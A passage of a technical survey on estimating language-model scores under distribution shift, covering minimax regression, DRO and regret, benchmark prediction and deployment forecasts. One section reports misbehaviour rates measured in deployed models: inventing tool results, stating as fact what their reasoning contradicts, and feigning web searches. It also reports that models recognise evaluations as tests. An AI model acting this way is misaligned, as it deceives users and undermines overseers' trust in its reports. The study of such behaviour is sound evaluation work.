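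*Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (Lei, Hu and Lee, 2021) assumes that the score function is linear, $m(x) = x^\top\beta$, and stays the same in deployment. It also assumes that the coefficient vector β has length at most r and that the noise in each of the n benchmark scores has variance σ². Among estimators of β that are linear in the scores, the paper looks for the one whose predictions on deployment inputs have the smallest worst-case squared error.

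Their estimator takes the ordinary least-squares coefficients and shrinks them towards zero. Suppose the features are uncorrelated in both populations, and let $s_i$ and $t_i$ be the mean square of feature i on the benchmark and in deployment. The estimator multiplies coefficient i by $(1 - \lambda/\sqrt{t_i})_+$, and its worst-case squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i \frac{t_i}{s_i}\Bigl(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t_i}}\Bigr)_+, \qquad \text{where } \lambda \text{ solves} \quad \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{s_i}\Bigl(\frac{\sqrt{t_i}}{\lambda} - 1\Bigr)_+ = r^2 .$$

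With λ = 0, this is the error of ordinary least squares. Most of it comes from features with large $t_i/s_i$, which vary a lot in deployment but little on the benchmark.

An error in coefficient $i$ adds $t_i$ times its square to the deployment loss. The estimator therefore shrinks a coefficient most when deployment inputs hardly vary in that feature, because the bias then adds little to the loss. Ridge regression, the standard way of shrinking coefficients, instead uses the multiplier $s_i/(s_i + \lambda)$, which does not depend on the deployment inputs.

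To see the difference, suppose an evaluator records 101 features, each with a mean square of 1, for 500 benchmark items. In deployment, one feature still has a mean square of 1, but the other 100 each have a mean square of 0.04. The noise variance is 0.25 and r is 0.1.

| Method | Multiplier for the main feature | Multiplier for the other 100 | Worst-case root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
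| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Ridge with the best λ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.045 |
| Minimax linear | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.026 |

Ridge treats all the features alike because they look alike on the benchmark. The minimax estimator nearly discards the 100 features that deployment hardly uses, which removes most of the noise. Lei and colleagues give an example in which ridge's disadvantage grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of features, even with the best λ. But they also show that if the coefficients are random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, ridge has the smallest average error of any linear estimator, whatever the deployment inputs look like. So an evaluator who finds such a distribution more plausible than the worst case has no reason to switch to the minimax estimator.

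If the noise is normal and the features vary along the same axes in both populations, the estimator's worst-case squared error is at most 1.25 times the smallest that any estimator could achieve, linear or not, so its root-mean-square error is at most about 12% above the minimum. The same factor holds if the evaluator only needs predictions along a single direction, as with an average score, which depends on the coefficients only through the average deployment input. When the axes differ, the best linear estimator has no simple formula, but it can be found with a convex program.

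Estimates of the $t_i$ from logged requests are enough, provided the requests far outnumber the features. The limit r is harder to obtain and, like the smoothness limit C, has to come from somewhere other than the benchmark. In simulations of covariate shift with 50 features and 2,000 source examples, Lei and colleagues used 200 labelled target examples for tuning, and their estimator beat ridge regression. An evaluator with 200 randomly chosen, graded deployment requests could instead average their scores, with a standard error of at most 0.035, so the method is more useful for individual predictions than for the overall score.

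m(x) may not be linear. If scores fall slowly at first and then steeply as items get harder, the best line for hard requests is steeper than the best line for easy ones, even though m(x) hasn't changed. In that case, Lei and colleagues first fit least squares with each item weighted by its density ratio, then shrink the result to limit the variance that large weights cause.

They also allow a conditional shift, in which the coefficient vector moves by at most γ. The evaluator then needs some graded deployment inputs and combines two regressions, one from each population. The guarantee is much weaker in this case, with a worst-case squared error within 27 times the best possible. In simulations with 2,000 source and 500 target labels, the combination did better than ridge regression on either dataset alone, and helped most when γ was about a fifth of r.

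### When every grade may be slightly off

So far the grades were noisy but right on average. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, let an adversary alter all the outcomes a little, in a coordinated way, as a language-model judge with a systematic bias might. The root-mean-square size of the changes can be at most ε, which is a limit on Wasserstein distance. For p coefficients and noise with standard deviation σ, they prove that the minimax squared error for predictions at the benchmark's own inputs is exactly

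$$\Bigl(\varepsilon + \sigma\sqrt{p/n}\Bigr)^2,$$

and that ordinary least squares attains it for every ε.

The upper bound holds because least squares projects the list of outcomes onto the patterns that the features can produce. A projection never lengthens a change, so the adversary can move the predictions by at most ε. The adversary reaches this limit by pushing the outcomes further in the direction that noise has already moved the fit.

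With 500 items, five coefficients and σ = 0.5, noise alone causes a typical error of 0.05. If the grades can also be off by 0.05, the worst-case error rises to 0.10. Using 50,000 items would lower it only to 0.055, and a more elaborate regression method would not lower it. Under these assumptions, an evaluator should spend any extra money on better grading. Robust methods, such as those based on medians, do help if the adversary can instead replace a small share of the grades with arbitrary values.

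This result is consistent with the gains from shrinking, because Chao and Dobriban place no limit on the coefficients, and Lei and colleagues' estimator also becomes least squares as r grows. The result measures error at the inputs the evaluator already has, so it doesn't cover a change of inputs. Grading errors can have a larger effect at other inputs. If a feature has a mean square of 0.04 on the benchmark, a grading error of 0.02 can change its coefficient by 0.02/0.2 = 0.10, which will affect predictions more on deployment inputs that vary more in this feature. The adversary's small changes are also more realistic for partial marks than for right-or-wrong grades, which can't change by 0.02.

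### Score functions that are only smooth

An evaluator who doubts that m(x) is linear can fall back on the assumption that it changes at a limited rate. Minimax weights handle one average under this assumption. For the whole regression function, Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, shows that a single number determines how fast the error shrinks as the benchmark grows. This number, the transferability index, is

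$$\gamma^* = \sup\bigl\{\gamma \ge 0 : \mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[p(X)^{-\gamma}\bigr] < \infty\bigr\},$$

where p is the density of the benchmark inputs. The expectation is large when many deployment inputs are of kinds that the benchmark rarely contains, so a low index means poor coverage.

With d features and a Lipschitz score function, a regression fitted to n benchmark items can achieve a squared error of about

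$$n^{-\min(\gamma^*,\; 2/(2+d))},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Zamolodtchikov also proves a matching lower bound, meaning that no method can achieve a better exponent for every pair of distributions with that index. The exponent 2/(2+d) is the usual one without any shift, so a shift slows learning only if the index falls below it.

Suppose difficulty is the only feature and is exponentially distributed in both populations, with a mean of 1 on the benchmark. The index is then 1 divided by the mean difficulty in deployment.

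| Mean difficulty in deployment | Index | Squared error shrinks like | Items needed to halve the typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 1 | $n^{-2/3}$ | 8 times as many |
| 2 | 0.5 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 16 times as many |
| 4 | 0.25 | $n^{-1/4}$ | 256 times as many |

The last exponent comes from deployment requests that are harder than any benchmark item, where the evaluator has almost no evidence about the scores. The hardest of n benchmark items usually has a difficulty of about ln n, and the share of deployment requests beyond that point is $e^{-(\ln n)/4} = n^{-1/4}$. This share is 18% with 1,000 items and still 3% with a million. If the mean deployment difficulty is 2 instead of 4, the share falls to 3% with only 1,000 items.

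Adding graded deployment requests to a benchmark can reduce error more than either sample's size would suggest. With an index of 0.25, 10,000 benchmark items and 100 graded deployment requests, the squared error is of order 0.10 from the benchmark alone, 0.046 from the deployment grades alone and 0.028 from both together, ignoring constants and logarithms. The benchmark gives accurate estimates of scores on easy inputs, and the few deployment grades cover the hard ones. Zamolodtchikov's method averages the scores of nearby items and uses fewer neighbours where items are sparse. It requires knowing how smooth m(x) is, but not the index.

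The theory assumes that the benchmark density changes little, relative to its size, over short distances. Exponential distributions satisfy this, but normal distributions don't, because their tails fall too steeply. A bigger problem in practice is that the index describes the far tail of a distribution, which can't be observed from a finite benchmark. If the benchmark has a hardest possible item and some deployment requests are harder, the index is zero and the error may never disappear, as in the example with a gap in difficulty.

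With ten features, the exponent without shift is only 1/6, so halving the typical error takes 4,096 times as many items. An index of 0.25 then does not make the rate any worse, because learning the function is already slower than covering the tail.

### Minimizing the largest loss or the largest regret

These guarantees mostly concern one deployment population. An evaluator who fits a single regression for several possible populations must also choose whether to minimize the largest loss (DRO) or the largest regret.

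Suppose there are two groups of requests that the recorded features can't tell apart, so the regression must predict the same number for both. Group A always earns a partial mark of 0.6. Each request in group B passes or fails, with a pass probability of 0.2. The expected squared losses of a prediction c are

$$R_A(c) = (c - 0.6)^2, \qquad R_B(c) = (c - 0.2)^2 + 0.16 .$$

The 0.16 is the variance of a pass-or-fail score with mean 0.2, which no prediction can remove.

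| Method | Prediction | Loss on A | Loss on B | Regret on A | Regret on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

DRO predicts group B's mean, so it is off by 0.4 on group A. It would make the same prediction if group A always scored any other value from 0 to 0.6. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, derive the general condition for this in linear regression. DRO returns the best coefficients for one group, without adjusting for the other groups, whenever that group's noise variance is at least as large as the loss those coefficients cause in each other group.

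The DRO prediction also depends on how the evaluator ran the test. If the evaluator runs each request ten times and records the average score, the noise in group B falls from 0.16 to 0.016. The balance point is then

$$(c - 0.6)^2 = (c - 0.2)^2 + 0.016, \qquad c = 0.38 .$$

The model's pass rates are the same as before, but the prediction has almost doubled. Minimax regret gives 0.4 in both cases. This seems a strong reason to use regret when the aim is to estimate scores. If the class of predictors includes the true m(x) for each population, regret equals the mean squared distance between the prediction and m(x), which the evaluator wants to keep small.

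A larger uncertainty set in DRO guards against larger shifts, but it also makes the predictor more cautious in the deployment that actually occurs. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) quantify this trade-off in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*.

The two objectives conflict here only because the regression predicts the same score for both groups. If the evaluator recorded each request's group, the regression could predict 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, which would be best under either objective. Under any covariate shift, m(x) is also best under either objective if the class of predictors includes it, because it has the smallest loss on every mix of inputs. The choice of objective matters when the regression is too simple to match m(x), or when m(x) differs between populations in a way that the features don't explain.

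### When the largest loss is the right target

The objective should include noise when someone has to pay for it. Suppose the company quotes each customer a chance of success and refunds an amount proportional to the squared difference between the quote and the result. A quote of 0.2 gives an expected refund of 0.16 units in both groups, and a quote of 0.4 raises it to 0.20 in group B. The company pays for the unpredictable part of the error as well as the avoidable part, so if it wants to cap the expected refund per request without knowing the mix of groups, DRO gives the right quote.

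Agarwal and Zhang describe another case that favours DRO, with three candidate predictors and two distributions. The table uses 0.01 for a margin that they leave as an arbitrary small number.

| Predictor | Loss on distribution 1 | Loss on distribution 2 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

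Minimax regret chooses the second predictor and DRO chooses the third. The third is arguably better, since its error is only 0.01 higher than the second's on distribution 1 and 0.50 lower on distribution 2. Minimax regret chooses poorly here because it compares every predictor's error on distribution 1 with that of the first predictor, which is perfect there but useless elsewhere.

### What the regret theorem guarantees

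Agarwal and Zhang's main theorem covers a regression that minimizes the largest regret on the data. It assumes that

- every possible deployment distribution is a reweighting of the benchmark by a function w from a finite list;
- no weight in w exceeds a constant $B_w$, and the mean of w² over the benchmark is at most $\sigma_w^2$;
- the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is Lipschitz in the prediction.

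With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted predictor $\hat f$ then satisfies, for every w on the list,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_w(\hat f) \le \inf_{f}\max_{w'}\mathrm{Regret}_{w'}(f) + O\Bigl(\max_{w'}\Bigl[\sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma_{w'}^2 D}{n}} + \tfrac{B_{w'} D}{n}\Bigr]\Bigr).$$

D measures complexity. It grows with the richness of the class of predictors and with the logarithms of 1/δ and of the length of the list.

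The first term on the right is the best worst-case regret that any predictor in the class can achieve. In the example with groups A and B it is 0.04, and more data will not reduce it. The second term shrinks as the sample grows, and $n/\sigma_w^2$ is essentially the effective sample size from importance weighting. The theorem therefore guarantees little when the benchmark has only ten hard items and half of the deployment inputs are hard.

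For squared loss and a convex class of predictors (one that contains every average of its members), the data-dependent part improves to order BD/n, where B caps all the weights, when the best worst-case regret is close to zero. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case in which DRO can't match this rate, because its largest loss approaches the optimum no faster than about $1/\sqrt n$. Subtracting the best predictor's loss on the same items, as regret does, cancels most of the sampling noise that makes an average loss fluctuate.

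The algorithm for computing the predictor alternates between two steps. It fits an ordinary regression to the reweighted data, then gives more weight to the distributions on which that fit has the most regret. With groups A and B, the weights end up equal, and the regression predicts their average of 0.4. Computation grows in proportion to the number of distributions on the list, so the method is better suited to an evaluator who can name a few dozen plausible deployments than to one who wants to allow every mix within some distance.

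### Populations that nobody has graded

The list has to include the real deployment distribution, but a guarantee can also cover some distributions outside the list. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) prove in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that a predictor's largest regret over all mixtures of the observed groups equals its largest regret over the groups themselves. The same was already known for squared error. So if regret is at most 0.04 on both A and B, it is also at most 0.04 on any mixture of their requests.

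The two objectives give different guarantees for a new group that isn't a blend of the observed ones. If the inputs have the same distribution in every group and the class of predictors contains weighted averages of the observed score functions, the regret guarantee also covers any group whose score function is such an average. Suppose a group C passes at random 40% of the time. DRO's prediction of 0.2 had a loss of 0.16 on both A and B, but its loss on C is $0.2^2 + 0.24 = 0.28$ because C is noisier than either. The prediction's regret on C is only 0.04, well below its regret of 0.16 on A.

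A method with good theory behind it can still fit poorly. In a simulation with three groups and 100 repetitions, Freni and colleagues measured the squared distance between each fitted function and the one that minimizes the largest loss. The average was 2.25 for their random forest and 6.97 for an ordinary forest. A neural network trained with DRO for the same objective did worst, at 11.88.

Mo and colleagues go further and treat the observed groups as a random sample from a larger collection. A company might have graded requests from K customers and want predictions for customers it hasn't signed yet. They bound the largest regret over every group that the collection could produce. Besides the usual sampling error within groups, the bound contains a term of roughly

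$$\Bigl(\frac{\log K}{K}\Bigr)^{1/\alpha},$$

where α describes how rare the bad groups are. The chance that a randomly chosen group comes within a small distance t of the worst one is about $t^\alpha$. If α is 1, doubling the number of customers roughly halves this term. If α is 5, halving it takes about 32 times as many customers, and high values are likely when customers differ in many ways at once.

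This assumes that the new customers are random draws from the same collection as the old ones. Mo and colleagues avoid the problem of the two-customer pilot by assuming that customers are statistically similar and observing many of them. The assumption fails if the sales team starts selling to a new industry.

### Features that never varied on their own

Even with unlimited benchmark data, an evaluator may be unable to determine the regression's largest loss under shift. Suppose the benchmark pairs long documents mainly with hard questions. Scores fall with document length, but the evaluator can't tell whether length causes the failures. If a new template in deployment makes every document longer without changing the questions, the regression might predict a large fall in scores that never happens.

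*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2024) analyses this problem for linear models with hidden common causes. The training data come from several environments that shift the features in only some directions, and the features' true effects can be learned from them only along those directions. Kostin and colleagues therefore take the worst case over both the future shifts and every model that fits the training data equally well.

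For a single feature that never shifted on its own, let K now be the largest size that its true coefficient could have, and let v be the mean square of its shift in deployment. If the predictor gives the feature a coefficient b, the shift adds up to

$$v\,(K + |b|)^2$$

to the expected squared loss, because the true effect may have size K and the opposite sign. Suppose the full coefficient vector has a length of at most 0.5 and the known part has a length of 0.3. Then $K = \sqrt{0.5^2 - 0.3^2} = 0.4$. With v = 0.25, a predictor that ignores the feature adds at most 0.04 to its loss, while one with b = 0.2 can add 0.09. Using the feature makes sense only if it reduces the rest of the loss by more than 0.05.

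When v is large enough, the best predictor ignores the feature, and its worst-case loss still grows in proportion to v. For smaller shifts, it uses the feature partially. Lei and colleagues' estimator, by contrast, shrinks a coefficient least when the feature varies a lot in deployment. The two approaches differ because Lei and colleagues assume that the relation between features and scores is the same in both populations, so benchmark data on a feature remain informative. Kostin and colleagues allow the relation to come from a hidden cause that does not change when the feature shifts.

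They tested the idea on gene-expression data from single cells. In each of 28 problems, they predicted the activity of one gene from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which researchers had knocked out one of the three predictor genes. The test data mixed that knockout with knockouts of the other two. When the test data contained only the knockout seen in training, existing methods that guard against those shifts did best. Once a third of the test cells had unfamiliar knockouts, those methods did worse than ordinary least squares, and the new predictor's lead grew with the share of cells with unfamiliar knockouts.

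Unlike many researchers with observational data, an evaluator can run an experiment to measure the effect of document length. The evaluator can take a random set of benchmark questions, attach longer documents to them and grade the model again. This varies length while holding the questions fixed, so the evaluator can estimate the unknown coefficient on length.

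## How score estimates have fared on language-model benchmarks and in deployment

The most direct way to check a score estimate is to make it from limited data and then measure the actual score. Some researchers predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from its results on a few items, then run the remaining items to check the prediction. Researchers at OpenAI have forecast how often a new model would misbehave and compared the forecasts with rates in real traffic.

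### Predicting a benchmark score from 50 items

Large benchmarks are expensive to run, so an evaluator may want to test a new model on a small part of a benchmark and predict its full score using earlier models' results. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of doing this on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. They divided the models into source models, whose complete results every method could use, and target models, for which each method could use results on only 50 items.

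The simplest method is to average the scores on 50 random items. A strong baseline also uses random items, but predicts the full score from the results on them, using a ridge regression fitted to the source models. Other methods choose the items by clustering, or use item response theory, which estimates the chance of a right answer from a model's ability and an item's difficulty.

One test used a random three quarters of all the models as source models. The other used the weakest half as source models and the best 30% as targets, as when a developer evaluates a new model that beats its predecessors. The table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, for six of the methods.

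| Method | Familiar models | Stronger models | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Random items with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Lasso regression | 3.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Item response theory with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Augmented weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

For familiar models, the regression reduced the error by 37% on average, and searching through 10,000 sets of items added little. For stronger models, the same regression had about three times the error of the plain average. Augmented weighting was the only method that still beat the plain average overall, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It is also the minimax choice among the 11 methods if the two tests are the possible states of the world, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

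More items hardly helped the regression. With 200 items, its error for stronger models was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0. One likely reason is that the regression, unlike the plain average, gives no weight to items that every source model got wrong, because results on those items never varied among the source models. Suppose every source model fails the same 40% of the items, and a new model solves half of those and all of the others. Its true score is 0.80, but the regression predicts at most about 0.60, however many items it uses.

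Augmented weighting is the doubly robust estimator with every weight equal to one, because the evaluator picks the items at random. For each target model, it predicts the result on an item from the source models' results on that item. Suppose a new model scores 0.66 on 50 of 1,000 items, and the regression predicts 0.64 for those items and 0.60 for the other 950. The sampled items were apparently slightly easier than the rest, so the method lowers the estimate to $0.66 - 0.95 \times 0.04 \approx 0.62$.

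The gain depends on how well the source models predict the new one. At best, the variance falls by a fraction about equal to the squared correlation between the predicted and actual item results. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the typical error by 13%, close to the 12.6% that Zhang and colleagues found for stronger models. With 200 items the gain was only 2.3%, partly because a small benchmark then has few items left to predict.

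They also conclude that the plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many items. That is true for stronger models, where the plain average with 100 items had an error of 3.1 points. Their average errors don't support it for familiar models, where the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 items and the regression had 2.9 with 50.

### Choosing the items and fitting a better regression

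Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, treat each item as a feature and the full score as the outcome. They choose items that are informative about the full score and overlap little with one another, then fit a kernel ridge regression. The regression also includes products of pairs of item results, so solving two particular items can change the estimated score by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

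The next table shows their results on seven benchmarks, with 30 source models and 10% of the items. In the last two error columns, they drew the source models from the weakest 70% or 50% and tested on the top 30%. Errors are root-mean-square, in percentage points. The final column, calculated from their rank correlations, is the share of model pairs each method put in the wrong order in the hardest test.

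| Method | Familiar models | Sources from weakest 70% | Sources from weakest 50% | Pairs in wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected items, kernel ridge | 1.93 | 8.58 | 11.36 | 24% |
| Item response theory with clustering | 2.35 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 13% |
| Clustering alone | 4.88 | 10.11 | 11.69 | 16% |
| Average of random items | 3.54 | 3.84 | 3.82 | 12% |
| Augmented weighting | 3.02 | 3.52 | 3.57 | 12% |

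Kernel ridge regression clearly performs best among familiar models, where it misorders only 8% of pairs. When the new models are stronger, augmented weighting has the smallest error, but it is only slightly better than the plain average, and their 95% intervals overlap. Every other method does worse than the plain average.

Bowyer and colleagues also held out whole model families, such as Qwen, and tested on those. The error of kernel ridge regression rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points. Testing on an unfamiliar developer's models therefore seems to add much less error than testing on models more capable than the source models. The regression is probably safe for tracking successive versions of a model during training, but not for evaluating the strongest model so far.

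Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, predict a new model's score from the scores of earlier models that gave similar answers. They compare what the models wrote, not only whether it was right. With a single question from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, their average error was 0.090, compared with 0.462 for the model's own score on that question. But giving every new model the average score of the earlier ones, without asking it anything, had an error of 0.093, so the question barely helped. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, one question reduced the error from 0.234 to 0.147. With 64 questions, however, the method's error was 0.070, while the new model's own average score on those questions had an error of 0.039.

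Their theorem assumes that scores change smoothly between models with similar answers and that every new model is close to some earlier models. The second assumption is a kind of overlap condition for models, and a model much stronger than all earlier ones may well violate it. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the earlier models answered different questions.

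*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing scores on 133 benchmarks, uses disagreement between several predictors as one sign that a prediction is unreliable. Disagreement may not reveal a bias that all the predictors share, such as underrating a model that solves problems no earlier model could.

### From a change of models to a change of items

In all these tests the models change while the items stay the same. In the running example, augmented weighting would accurately estimate the benchmark score as 0.82, but the company's deployment score would still be 0.70.

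The error figures therefore don't apply when the items change, but the reasons for the errors still do. A regression over models or inputs can fit well within the range of its data and fail badly outside it. A correction based on a random sample from the target population removes most of the bias even when the regression is poor. For a deployment score, that sample must consist of deployment requests or correctly weighted benchmark items.

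The two large comparisons didn't include a minimax linear or semilinear estimator, but we can calculate how the semilinear one would perform with 50 random items from a large benchmark. It would multiply the sample score's distance from 0.5 by 0.876. Its typical error would then be 0.062 at every true score, while the plain average's can be as high as 0.071. This guarantee doesn't depend on earlier models, so it also holds for stronger new ones. But for a model with a true score of 0.90, the plain average has a typical error of only 0.042. Strong new models often score high on existing benchmarks, so the semilinear estimator would tend to be less accurate than the plain average for the same models that the regressions estimate poorly.

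### Replaying real conversations before a release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested forecasts of how a model would behave in real use. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next response, and an automated grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations. The share of bad responses is an average score over requests, so the forecast estimates $\theta_Q$ using requests to the earlier model as the items.

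The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. In the main test, the researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4. They improved the method after the release, but finalized the forecasts before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

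| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation may only reflect that some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. A more demanding test is whether the simulation beats a forecast that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, it did so in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better overall. Based on the published rates, the median error across categories was a factor of about 1.5 with either method.

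The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed substantially. It was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. An evaluator doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much, but a forecast of a large change, such as the one for tool results, is worth taking seriously.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the standard tests did so in seven. In three of the six misses, the tests showed no difference between models because none had failed any of the prompts about extremism. The standard tests are also a poor guide to how common a behaviour is in real use. GPT-5.2 failed 19%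 of the difficult harassment prompts, about 340 times its failure rate in real use.

The replayed conversations were also much harder to recognize as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from every conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. OpenAI has included estimates from production-like traffic in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

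### Where the forecasts went wrong

The worst forecast was for the calculator behaviour, which was 21 times as common as predicted. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. These replays have the right mix of requests, so any error beyond sampling noise must come from differences between the test environment and the real product. Comparing them with the replays of GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of the change in requests.

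The change in requests corresponds to covariate shift. A difference in the environment acts like conditional shift, because the same request gets a different response in the test than it would in use. Differences in the environment caused most of the largest errors. If the test had copied the environment perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Reweighting the conversations could have reduced only the smaller part of the error, which came from the change in requests.

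The researchers mainly blame a mismatch in the software that generated the responses, which they have since fixed. Tool results are harder to reproduce because they depend on files and websites that change. In a separate experiment with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a language model simulated the tools. Another model was then given pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had access to the original code and past tool results, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 11.6% of the time when the simulator had neither.

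A deployment forecast also needs to specify dates, because in the median category a single model's rate varied more from week to week than it changed between successive models. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers later thought they should have used only the most recent conversations.

### Forecasts from old public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see a company's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These conversations differ from current traffic because people now use the models differently. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

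Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred responses from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand, but not to tell whether a new model misbehaves twice as often as the old one.

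The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, where the model uses tools over many steps. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little agentic work. Sheahan and Carroll took a random subset of WildChat and did not reweight it to resemble current use. A density-ratio correction might therefore improve the forecasts for ordinary conversation, where WildChat has the right kinds of request in the wrong proportions, but it can't supply the missing agentic requests.

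### Users who change the score

A model can also score differently on the same question when a real user asks it. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users ask the models benchmark questions through their own accounts, where earlier conversations can affect the answers. The results differed meaningfully from standard test results, which come from a model with no memory of a user. If x records only the question, this difference is a conditional shift.

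Users adapt their prompts to the model, so each model also has its own deployment population. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a benchmark and a live experiment can therefore rank two models differently. The paper gives a condition under which the rankings must agree, but checking it requires information about how each model changes the prompts. Replayed conversations come from users of the old model, so they don't capture how users would adapt to the new one. This may not have been a large problem for the forecasts by Williams and colleagues, because they found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

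A company that has already run many live experiments can check whether changes in its benchmark score predicted changes in the outcome it cares about. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) argues that only such a record, from changes comparable to the next one, justifies skipping the live experiment, however accurate the benchmark score is. In the paper's example, which uses data from the website Upworthy, the offline measure was precise but only weakly related overall to the online results.

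## Setting the size of the allowed shift and checking the guarantee

In the running example, the worst-case score of 0.74 was too high because the set allowed hard inputs to become at most twice as common. Allowing a factor of five would have been safe, but it would have lowered the guaranteed score to 0.50, the score when every request is hard. The benchmark results cannot determine the right factor. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li and colleagues say that the training data alone likewise give no principled way to set the radius when fitting a predictor. An evaluator can instead base the choice on past shifts, a sample of deployment inputs, or the decision that depends on the score.

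### Using past shifts

Suppose the company has logs for the 19 months from May 2025 to November 2026, and the monthly share of hard requests ranged from 41% to 58%. With two types of input, a hard share h has a chi-squared divergence of $(h-0.2)^2/0.16$ from the benchmark. The largest divergence so far is therefore 0.90, and a chi-squared ball of that radius contains every month on record.

If the months are exchangeable, the next one has at most a 1 in 20 chance of setting a new record. The chance that at least one of the next three months does so is at most 3/22, or 14%. If a company has only four past quarters on record, the next quarter has up to a 1 in 5 chance of falling outside the range. The same reasoning works for a new customer or site, but the chance then depends on the number of customers or sites on record, not the number of requests.

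Exchangeability fails if there is a trend. If the hard share has risen every month, next month's share will probably be the highest yet. The logs also can't show the effect of a change that has never happened, such as a new product line. And although the logs show how the inputs varied, they don't show how the model's accuracy varied unless someone graded the old answers.

### Using a sample of deployment inputs

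If 200 of 400 recent requests are hard, the 95% interval for the hard share is 45% to 55%. At 55% the score would be 0.68. A sample like this can set the radius, and it also shows the direction of the shift. The evaluator can therefore reweight the benchmark to an even mix and use an uncertainty set only for sampling error in the mix and any change after the sample.

The distance gets harder to measure as the evaluator records more features. Suppose the features divide requests into k types, the benchmark shares are known, and the mix has not changed. The chi-squared divergence measured from N logged requests still averages (k − 1)/N because of sampling noise. With 101 types and 400 requests, that average is 0.25.

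A sample of inputs also misses conditional shift, such as the earlier fall in accuracy on hard requests from 0.50 to 0.30.

### Finding the shift that would change the decision

The evaluator can avoid choosing a size by working backwards from the decision, as with the break-even value of C. Suppose the company needs a score of at least 0.60. If accuracy on each type stays the same, the hard share would have to reach 75% before the score fell to that level. The highest monthly share on record is 58%, so the decision looks fairly safe.

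But this break-even point considers only one kind of change. If accuracy on hard requests can fall as well, much smaller changes are enough.

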